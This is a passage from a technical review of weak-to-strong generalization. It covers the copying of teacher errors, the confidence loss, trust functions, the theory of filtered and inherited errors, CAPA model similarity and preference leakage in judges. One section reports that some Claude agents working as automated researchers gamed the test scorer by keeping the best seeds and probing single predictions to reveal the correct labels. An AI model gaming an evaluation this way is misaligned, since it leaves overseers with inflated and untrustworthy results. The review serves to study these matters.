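On the language tasks, training seems to have elicited abilities the student already had. On many of these tasks, the largest models did about as well with five examples in the prompt as they did after training on correct labels. Training on weak labels, some of them wrong, also made the right answers easier to extract from the student's internal activations. Burns and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to these activations using correct labels, and it was right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% of the time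 on models first trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

The students did copy some errors. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers at a rate well above the teachers' accuracy. Suppose a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time. Even if the student agrees with every correct label, the other 10 percentage points of agreement must be on wrong labels, so it has copied at least a third of the teacher's errors.

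Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they should have been better able to fit any pattern in the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can't easily learn to reproduce a smaller model's errors from a limited amount of data. To test what happens when copying is easy, they added the teacher's label to every prompt, worded as the user's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They warn that future models may predict human errors just as easily, because they learn from so much human text.

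Their most successful remedy was a change to the loss that lets the student stick to its own view. Let $f$ be the student's probability that the answer is "yes", $f_w$ the teacher's probability, and $\hat f$ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. With CE for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the new loss is:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

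This is the same as training the student towards the mixture $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value used for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student stays close to 0.8. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels have the most influence at the beginning.

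With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student agreed with its teacher less often, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training. The method also reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it can't be expected to help where those are confidently wrong. And it needs a rough estimate of how many answers should be "yes", which makes it hard to use outside simple classification.

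### What nine Claude agents found

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues revisited the problem with newer models and let AI agents search for better methods. The task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, training the student on its own judgements without a teacher, and training it to write critiques that help the teacher judge. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary published in April, reports a cost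 of about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent time.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. The best, with a PGR of 0.93, begins without labels. It shows the student each pair of answers in both orders and looks for a direction in the student's internal activations whose reading reverses when the order changes. Such a direction may separate good answers from bad ones, but the search doesn't show which end is good, so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where this direction and the teacher's label agree.

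After that, the method no longer uses the teacher. It makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make the student's judgements on unlabelled pairs more confident and more consistent when the order of the answers is swapped. The final prediction combines 16 students trained this way.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the correct label as unknown and estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. It combines this estimate with the untrained student's opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student thinks that answer A is better with probability 0.8, the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right about 65% of the time on such examples. The odds in favour of A are

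$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 2.2$$

so the new label is A, with probability 0.68. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would be only 0.31 and the teacher's choice would stand. The student trains on the new labels, its improved predictions replace its original opinion, and the procedure runs again.

The remaining three methods are simpler:

- One keeps the half of the examples whose labels fit best with the student's internal representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label (0.75).
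- One trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate (0.68).
- One makes a label less certain if the student hardly gets better at predicting it during a trial run (0.62).

The 0.97 probably overestimates how well these methods work on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by training with many random seeds and keeping whichever scored best on the test, or by changing single predictions to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct labels. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even agents that didn't cheat chose their methods by the test score.

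Results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. According to Wen and colleagues, this method relied heavily on the untrained student's judgements, which were much poorer for code.

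Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chatbot answers people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method uses the student's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, but those preferences were too weak when the model had to answer simply "A" or "B". They suspect that letting the model reason first would have worked better, but they did not try this.

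Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as the method based on Bayes' rule, whose PGR of 0.78 was not the highest. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would do at that scale.

### Weighting pairs by a weak judge's confidence

The students above learned to judge answers. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a weak judge to train students that write them. The judge is a language model with only 125 or 500 million parameters. It trains on a set of pairs that people have labelled, learns to give each answer a score $s$, and then ranks the answers in the remaining pairs. The student trains on these by DPO, but each pair's loss is multiplied by a weight:

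$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_c - s_r) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $\sigma(s_c - s_r)$ is the judge's probability that the chosen answer is better, and the rest of the formula rescales it from 0.5–1 to 0–1. If the scores differ by 0.2, the probability is 0.55 and the weight is 0.10. If they differ by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the weight is 0.76, so the second pair counts more than seven times as much.

In the paper's best-known result, a student trained this way with 20% of the human labels beat one trained by ordinary DPO with all of them, 70.3% to 69.7%. These scores measure how often a separate reward model preferred the trained student's answer to that of the same model before preference training. Each score comes from a single run, so a 0.6-point difference is weak evidence that the first student is better.

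A broader comparison gives stronger support. It covers two students and four datasets on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization. With human labels for 30% of the pairs, the weighted method beat DPO with all the human labels in seven of the eight cases, by 1.0 to 12.3 points, and lost by 2.0 points in the other.

These scores are also hard to compare because the students had different starting models. Each student first trained by SFT on the answers that its own labels marked as chosen, so a student may look better because its starting model was worse. Afzali and colleagues also compared two finished 7B students directly. On all four datasets, the reward model scored the answers of the student trained with the weighted judge higher more than half the time.

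The judge's labels can be better than human ones even though the judge agrees with people only 60% to 69% of the time, because human labels are inconsistent and many pairs have no clear winner. In one pair, both answers are "You're welcome", and a person still had to choose one. The judge gave this pair a weight of 0.03, whereas ordinary DPO would count it as much as any other.

Weighting the pairs also worked better than discarding the lower-confidence ones. With a 7B student, keeping only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence gave an average score of 66.9%, while weighting all the pairs gave 72.7%. Increasing the judge from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters added little, raising agreement with people from 62.5% to 65.7%.

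The method failed when the judge had to label new answers from the student during training. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, a 3B student scored 55.1% with the weak judge and 85.3% with a public reward model. The weights didn't help, since the score without them was 56.3%. On summaries, the student with the weak judge scored 46.2%, which means it got worse. Both the weak judge and the public reward model have about half a billion parameters, so the judge's size can't explain the gap. Afzali and colleagues think the student's new answers were too different from the older ones the judge had trained on.

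Weighting by confidence also does not stop a judge's bias from reaching the student. When 80% of the judge's training pairs were about helpfulness and 20% about harmlessness, the student gained 3.5 points on helpfulness and lost 4.4 on harmlessness compared with an even mixture. Afzali and colleagues then mislabelled the harmful answer as better in some of the judge's training pairs. As the share of such pairs rose from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with confidence weights and from 70.1% to 62.2% without them.

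### Learning when to trust the teacher

A teacher's confidence is a poor guide to which labels are correct if the teacher is often sure of wrong answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small, separate network to estimate whether each of the teacher's answers is correct. The network takes as input the teacher's internal activations at the last token of the answer. They train it on a dataset with known answers, then use it to score the teacher's labels on other data. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

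The table shows some of their results, as percentages of correct answers. "Random" and "trusted" refer to equally large selections of the teacher's labels.

| Task | Teacher → student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
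| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The first row shows that PGR can be misleading when the student is already far better than its teacher. The untrained student would have a PGR of 0.81. Random weak labels would raise this only to 0.83, and trusted ones to 0.99. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score. By that measure, random weak labels produced 12% of the improvement that correct labels did, and trusted labels produced 96%.

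Careful label selection mattered much less for the Qwen students. Training on randomly selected labels produced 87% of the possible improvement on general knowledge and 84% on mathematics. Although only about 69% of the trusted mathematics labels were correct, the student trained on them scored within a point of the one trained on correct answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call their results "near-lossless", meaning that a statistical test found no significant difference from training on correct labels. On general knowledge, five of the eight students showed no significant difference, one was significantly better and two were worse. On chess, four of the eight were better, one was about the same and three were worse. The OLMo2 students fell well below the ceiling on chess, as the 13-point shortfall in the table shows.

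The knowledge and mathematics experiments also test whether a trust function works on data it wasn't trained on. For general knowledge, the function was trained on MMLU and then scored answers on five other question sets. With the Qwen teacher, its AUROC, a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, was above 0.99 on three sets, 0.85 on science questions (SciQ) and 0.76 on questions about social situations (SocialIQA). With the OLMo2 teacher, its AUROC on SocialIQA was only 0.69, and a quarter of the trusted labels were wrong.

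The near-perfect scores are surprising for such small teachers. One possible explanation is that the teachers had seen those questions during pretraining. Trust functions worked less well when the format also changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. For chess, the trust function was therefore trained on puzzles of the same kind, so those results are not evidence about distribution shift.

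On chess, a student trained on the teacher's trusted labels could beat one trained on correct labels. The two students trained on different sets of puzzles of the same size. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the 14B student scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% with the teacher's moves. So most of the advantage came from which puzzles the student saw. The trusted puzzles were easier than average, but a student trained on a random selection of equally easy puzzles, with the teacher's labels, scored only 35.9%.

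In a further experiment, each trained student labelled puzzles for the next larger one. After several steps from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the last student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. Without the trust function, the chain reached 39.1%, only a point more than direct teaching without it. Small steps seem to help much more if each one removes some of the errors before the next student learns from the labels.

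### Using weak labels selectively

The methods that worked best all give some weak labels more influence than others, which requires information that the labels themselves don't contain. The confidence loss and most of the Claude agents' methods get this information from the student. Afzali and colleagues get it from the judge's confidence, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues get it from correct answers to other questions.

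How much this helps depends on how bad the labels are. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the teacher was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. That fits the later results, since Afzali and colleagues gained from weighting with judges at the bottom of that range. With better labels, removing errors may not make up for losing so many examples.

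A teacher's confidence is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that labels given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and adds that the student should not train on weak labels for too long. Which of the teacher's errors persist in the student also depends on how similar the two models are.

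If the student's judgement determines which labels to trust, training can make the student more consistent and bring out what it partly knows, but correct labels that contradict its firm mistakes will have little effect. The failures on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 both happened where the student's judgement was unreliable. Selecting labels this way is therefore best suited to elicitation, and a developer who wants to teach the student something new needs other evidence about which labels are right.

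Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small set of correct labels for the new task to choose a trust threshold for the teacher's labels, aiming for at most 10% wrong labels. The threshold kept the error rate below 10% on the remaining data, but it discarded 84% of the teacher's labels. Discarding that many is practical when a small model can label almost unlimited data, but much less so when questions are scarce.

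## Which of the teacher's mistakes does the student copy?

In theory, a student copies the mistakes that it can represent and filters out the rest. For example, a student that can only fit straight lines would copy only the linear part of the teacher's error.

Suppose a student fits a straight line to a teacher's answers for the inputs −1, 0 and 1, and the correct answers lie on the line y = x. One teacher answers 0, −2 and 2. Its errors are 1, −2 and 1, which gives a mean squared error of 2. But the straight line closest to these answers is y = x, so the student learns the correct answers exactly. A second teacher answers 0, 1 and 2, which is 1 too high every time. Its mean squared error is only 1, but its answers lie on the line y = x + 1, so its student copies the whole error and ends up less accurate than the first teacher's student.

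### Inherited and filtered errors

Let $f$ be the correct answers, $g$ the teacher's answers and $e = g - f$ the teacher's errors. The student looks for the function closest to $g$, in mean squared difference, among those it can express. If adding or rescaling such functions always gives another one, as with straight lines, then the search is a projection. It keeps the part of $g$ that the student can express, $Pg$, and removes the rest, $Qg$. The teacher's errors split in the same way:

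$$\|e\|^2 = \underbrace{\|Pe\|^2}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{\|Qe\|^2}_{\text{filtered}}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the average square over all inputs. The two parts are at right angles, so their squares add as in Pythagoras' theorem. If the student can express the truth, then $Pf = f$ and the student learns $Pg = f + Pe$. Its error is then only the inherited part, so its average squared error is lower than the teacher's by the average square of the filtered part.

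In this case the filtered part is also the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call its average square the misfit. They proved that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

under a weaker condition than the one above. The student's set of functions only has to be convex, which means that a mixture of any two functions in the set is also in the set. To see why this is enough, picture a triangle with the truth, the teacher and the student at its corners. The student is the point of the set closest to the teacher. The angle at the student's corner must be at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. In such a triangle, the square of the side from teacher to truth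 is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

The theorem applies to a neural network if training adjusts only its final linear layer. It covers squared loss, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves a similar result for other losses, including the cross-entropy loss used in classification. When the student's set is not convex, that result applies to a weighted average of several students, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of students grows.

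Charikar and colleagues tested the idea on chemical data. Their student was a 12-layer network that had trained at length on molecules, and their teachers were two-layer networks with much less training. The student's gain was close to the misfit. They also suggest choosing the teacher whose error minus misfit is smallest. In predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight teachers. That teacher's student had an error of 1.07, above the theorem's limit of 0.90, probably because the student could not fully represent the true function or because there were too few data. The rule also requires knowing each teacher's true error, which takes some correct labels to measure.

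Disagreement with the teacher can also be a bad sign. When Charikar and colleagues had the stronger network teach the weaker one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened when the larger network was the student but both networks had little pretraining data. The smaller network had learned the better representation of the data, which made it the stronger model despite its size.

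### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best one

The table compares two teachers that each have a squared error of 5, but whose errors split differently. "Floor" is the error that would remain even if the student trained on correct answers, because the student cannot fully express the truth.

| | Inherited part | Filtered part | Teacher's error | Student's error, floor 0 | Student's error, floor 2 |
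|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Teacher B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

In the straight-line example, two teachers could be equally accurate even though teacher A is 1 too high everywhere with a large zigzag error on top, and teacher B is 2 too high everywhere with a small zigzag. With a floor of 0, teacher B's student would have four times the squared error of teacher A's student.

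The last column comes from *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), which studies how to choose among several weak teachers. With a floor, the student's gain is the teacher error it filters out minus the floor, which is the error it adds. Teacher B's student filters out 1 and adds 2, so it is worse than its teacher.

Li and Cai prove that the size of the teachers' errors and the correlations between them are not enough to determine how well the student will do, even when both are known completely. A developer who gives the most weight to the most accurate teachers can therefore weight the teachers badly. They would nearly ignore a teacher with a huge error that the student would filter out, although it might be the best teacher available. In a simulation where the teachers' errors had this kind of structure, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student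 was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions.

Unlabelled data can't show which teacher to use. A developer can train a student on each teacher's answers and measure how much each student disagrees with its teacher. When the student can represent the truth, this disagreement equals the student's gain over its teacher, but it doesn't reveal the error the student inherits. In the straight-line example, one teacher leads to y = x and the other to y = x + 1, and the developer can't tell from the unlabelled data which line is right.

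Li and Cai give an example in which the best choice reverses. Each input has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the student can use only $u$ and $z$. Teacher 1 answers $2u + z + v$ and teacher 2 answers $-2u + z - v$. The truth is either $\tfrac12 u + v$ or its exact opposite. The inputs and the teachers' answers are the same in both cases, so unlabelled data look the same too. The squared errors, which follow from these formulas, do not:

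| | Truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student of the two teachers' average | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In each case the worse teacher's student gains 3 and the better teacher's student loses 1. A developer who picked the teacher whose student gained most would therefore pick the worse teacher. This is also a reason not to choose teachers by PGR. Averaging the two teachers' answers works better than choosing between them, because their errors on $u$ mostly cancel.

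A small number of correct labels can be enough to choose between teachers. According to Li and Cai, the number needed depends on how many teachers are compared, not on how complex the student is. With ten teachers, the expected loss from weighting them wrongly is at most proportional to nine divided by the number of correct labels. All of their experiments use synthetic data, and they leave open how often accuracy and value differ in practice.

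### Stopping early, regularization and limited data

A large student can often express everything its teacher can. With unlimited data and enough training, such a student would copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. It can still do better than the teacher if something prevents it from copying the teacher completely.

Stopping training early can keep the student from copying some of the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies very wide networks in which only the last layer trains. A student that trains indefinitely reproduces the teacher, but it learns some patterns in the teacher's answers faster than others. After training time $t$, it has learned a share $1 - e^{-\psi t}$ of a pattern with speed $\psi$. At $t = 5$, it has learned 99% of a pattern with speed 1 but only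 5% of a pattern with speed 0.01. If the truth consists of fast patterns and the teacher's errors of slow ones, a student that stops here has learned most of the truth and few of the errors.

Oliveira and Paquette also find a limit to how much the student can improve on the teacher. If the truth has size 1, the student's error cannot be smaller than the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's is at least 0.0001. The student comes close to this limit when it learns all parts of the truth at the same speed. When the truth mixes patterns that are learned quickly and slowly, no single stopping time suits all of them. This may partly explain why Burns and colleagues gained so little from stopping at the best moment in reward modelling, although they did not test this explanation.

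Regularization, which penalizes large parameters, works in a similar way by shrinking what the student learns. Li and Cai give the example of a student that always learns half of what its teacher says. If the correct answer is 1, the student gets it right when the teacher answers 2, but answers 0.5 when the teacher is right. Whether shrinking helps therefore depends on how the teacher is wrong. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a regularized student's error can fall at a faster rate than its teacher's as data grows, even when the teacher's error never falls to zero. This cannot happen if the teacher's size and regularization were already optimal, so part of the student's gain in these models comes from correcting for a badly tuned teacher.

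Limited data can have the same effect without early stopping or regularization. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a teacher and a student that are the same kind of linear model and learn by the same rule, which picks the smallest coefficients when several sets fit the data equally well.

Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0) and the teacher has learned (1, 1), so its second coefficient is off by 1. The student trains on a single input, (3, 1), which the teacher labels 3 + 1 = 4. Many pairs of coefficients fit this label, and the student learns the one with the smallest norm, (1.2, 0.4). Its first coefficient is off by 0.2, but its second is off by only 0.4. On the inputs (3, 1) and (3, −1), the student's mean squared error is 0.52, compared with the teacher's 1. If the student also trains on (3, −1), which the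 teacher labels 2, only (1, 1) fits both labels, so the student copies the teacher exactly.

The student's gain depends on the true coefficients. If they had been (1, 1), the teacher would have been perfect and the student with one label would have been worse. In general, a student with few labels keeps more of what the teacher learned about features that vary a lot than about features that vary little. This helps when the teacher's errors are mainly in the features that vary little. If all features vary equally, the true coefficients and the teacher's errors shrink by the same proportion in the student, and it gains nothing.

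The student therefore usually outperforms the teacher only within a certain range of label counts. In one of Zeinalpour and Najafi's simulations, with 400 coefficients, the student began to outperform the teacher at about 17 labels, and its advantage shrank to zero as the number of labels approached 400. The range can also have a gap. With noisier data and more unequal feature variances, the student was better than the teacher with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

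Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more capacity than the teacher, so that both the number of labels and the student's width can limit what it copies. Whichever is scarcer filters the teacher's errors, and it has to be neither too small nor too large. Increasing the other only reduces random error in what the student learns. If neither is scarce, the student copies the teacher exactly. They point out that *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports a similar pattern in language models, where the student's advantage over a weaker teacher eventually disappears as the number of teacher-labelled examples grows. This similarity is encouraging but does not establish that the cause is the same.

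### What the linear models leave out

In all of these models, the features are fixed and training only changes how the student combines them. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features too, so the student may become able to copy an error that it could not copy at the start of training. These models also predict a single number for each input, whereas a language model writes long answers in which one error leads to another. The results from these models do not directly cover DPO.

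What a student can learn also differs from what it learns easily. Larger students can represent more errors, but in the experiments of Burns and colleagues they copied fewer, so ability alone doesn't determine which errors a student copies. For language models, the useful version of the theory is probably that a student inherits the errors it can easily learn from its data.

### Measuring shared mistakes

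Nobody can compute in advance which errors a large language model will learn easily, but how often the teacher and student already make the same mistakes is a rough guide. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure of this overlap for multiple-choice questions.

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree on the correct answers. CAPA therefore compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate:

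$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, it is the sum of the products of the two models' probabilities for each option. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance calculated as if each model always gave the correct option the average probability it gives correct options across all questions, and divided the rest equally among the wrong options.

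For example, suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right on 49% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so the expected agreement is 0.52. If the two models actually agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, but CAPA counts them only if they are the same.

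### Does a teacher that makes different mistakes help more?

Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with four small teachers of one to three billion parameters and three students of seven to nine billion. They used 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, with the confidence loss that lets the student keep its own predictions. Before training, they used CAPA to measure how similar each teacher was to its student. Students gained more from teachers that were less like them, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and the gain.

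Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. A teacher that knows a task much better than the student will often disagree with it and have a lot to teach it. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35. Similarity then explains about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained, compared with 72% of all the variation before the adjustment. The remaining link is real but modest, and it is only a correlation, since the researchers had no way to make a teacher less similar without changing its ability.

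The average accuracies show that these "weak" teachers were not weak in every sense:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Small teacher, trained on correct labels | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the teacher or the student trained on correct labels gets right | 89.2% |

The teacher was smaller than the student, but it had already trained on the task, and its accuracy was 4.1 points above the student's starting accuracy. Some of the student's 7.4-point gain may therefore be ordinary learning from a more accurate teacher.

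Burns and colleagues attributed such gains to elicitation. Goel and colleagues propose a second source, complementary knowledge, which the teacher has and the student lacks. To separate the two, they looked at test questions that either the teacher or a student trained on correct labels got right, but not both. A student trained on the teacher's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the student trained on correct labels got right, which they attribute to elicitation. It also correctly answered 42.2% of those that only the teacher got right, which they attribute to complementary knowledge.

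The second figure is weaker evidence than the first. The tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would get half of these questions right. A student retrained on correct labels with a different random seed would also get some of them right without learning anything from the teacher. The table implies that these questions are also rare, making up about 2.9% of the test questions, compared with about 10% for those where only the teacher was wrong. By this estimate, complementary knowledge accounts for at most 1.2 points of the student's accuracy and elicitation for about 7.2.

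A student that combined its own knowledge perfectly with the teacher's would do better still, reaching 89.2%, nearly three points above the usual ceiling. Goel and colleagues found that the student fell back on its earlier judgement more often on new questions than on those it had trained on, so it didn't fully absorb what the teacher knew.

The teacher's similarity to the student only partly indicates how much of the teacher's error the student will inherit. If both models already make the same mistake, the teacher's preferences won't correct it in the student. But the student can also easily learn a mistake from the teacher that it would never make by itself, such as always preferring the longer answer. In a CAPA score computed before training, this mistake would count as a useful difference between the models.

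The result is consistent with the finding in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, because the two findings concern different kinds of similarity. When a student learns from the teacher's token probabilities, it helps if the two models would continue a text in similar ways. Having the same knowledge doesn't help, and in that paper a larger teacher with the same training as the student taught it nothing. The most useful teacher would therefore write like the student but make different mistakes.

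### Are models becoming more alike?

Such teachers may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

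Goel and colleagues do not establish why the models agree. It may be because developers train on much of the same text, and increasingly on the outputs of each other's models. Some of the agreement could also come from errors in the tests, because good models would tend to give the same answer to a question whose official answer is wrong.

Multiple-choice results can also reflect a model's preference for particular answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might point to missing knowledge. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a letter preference. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions, and it came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Weak teachers are often about this size, so a low CAPA could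 partly reflect a teacher's habit of choosing "A" rather than knowledge the student lacks. Rotating the options before measuring similarity would help rule this out.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that at least one of them gets wrong. Each model answers every question five times, so the measure also captures mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. This measure is closer to what matters in choosing a teacher or a judge, because the second model is useful if it is right where the first one is wrong.

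There is some evidence that models share errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who gave it a low probability has a large error. The 0.77 figure therefore probably overstates how far the models share faults.

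### Judges that share the student's mistakes

Similarity causes a different problem when the teacher is a judge. If a judge holds the same false belief as the model it is judging, it will mark the mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the official answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

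Across all judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In preference training, such a judge would sometimes choose an answer because it contains an error the judge shares, and the student would learn to make that error more often. Using a judge other than the student is not enough to prevent this if the two models are similar.

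A judge can also favour a student because the student has learned the judge's style. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) studied what happens when the model that wrote a student's training data is related to the model that later judges the student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, and used the same three models to compare the students.

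The preference leakage score measures how much more often each judge prefers its own student than the other judge does. If judge A prefers student A in 60% of comparisons and judge B prefers it in 40%, judge A's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The score averages this percentage across both judges. With a Mistral 7B student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, roughly equivalent to a 62% to 38% split. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The results for a larger Qwen student were similar. Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, so the effect may depend on how much the two judges' preferences differ.

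For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the generator and the judge:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

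The second and third rows show that a judge's preferences can survive two rounds of training. One Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers and a second on the first model's answers, yet the judge still favoured the second almost as strongly as the first. A developer who knows only the source of the second model's training data would not notice its connection to the judge.

The score depends heavily on how the student learns. It was 23.6% under SFT on the teacher's written answers, but 5.2% when the teacher only ranked pairs of answers and the student trained by DPO. Adding four of the teacher's answers to the prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%. So a student seems to pick up much less of a teacher's style from its rankings than from its writing, though this is only one comparison.

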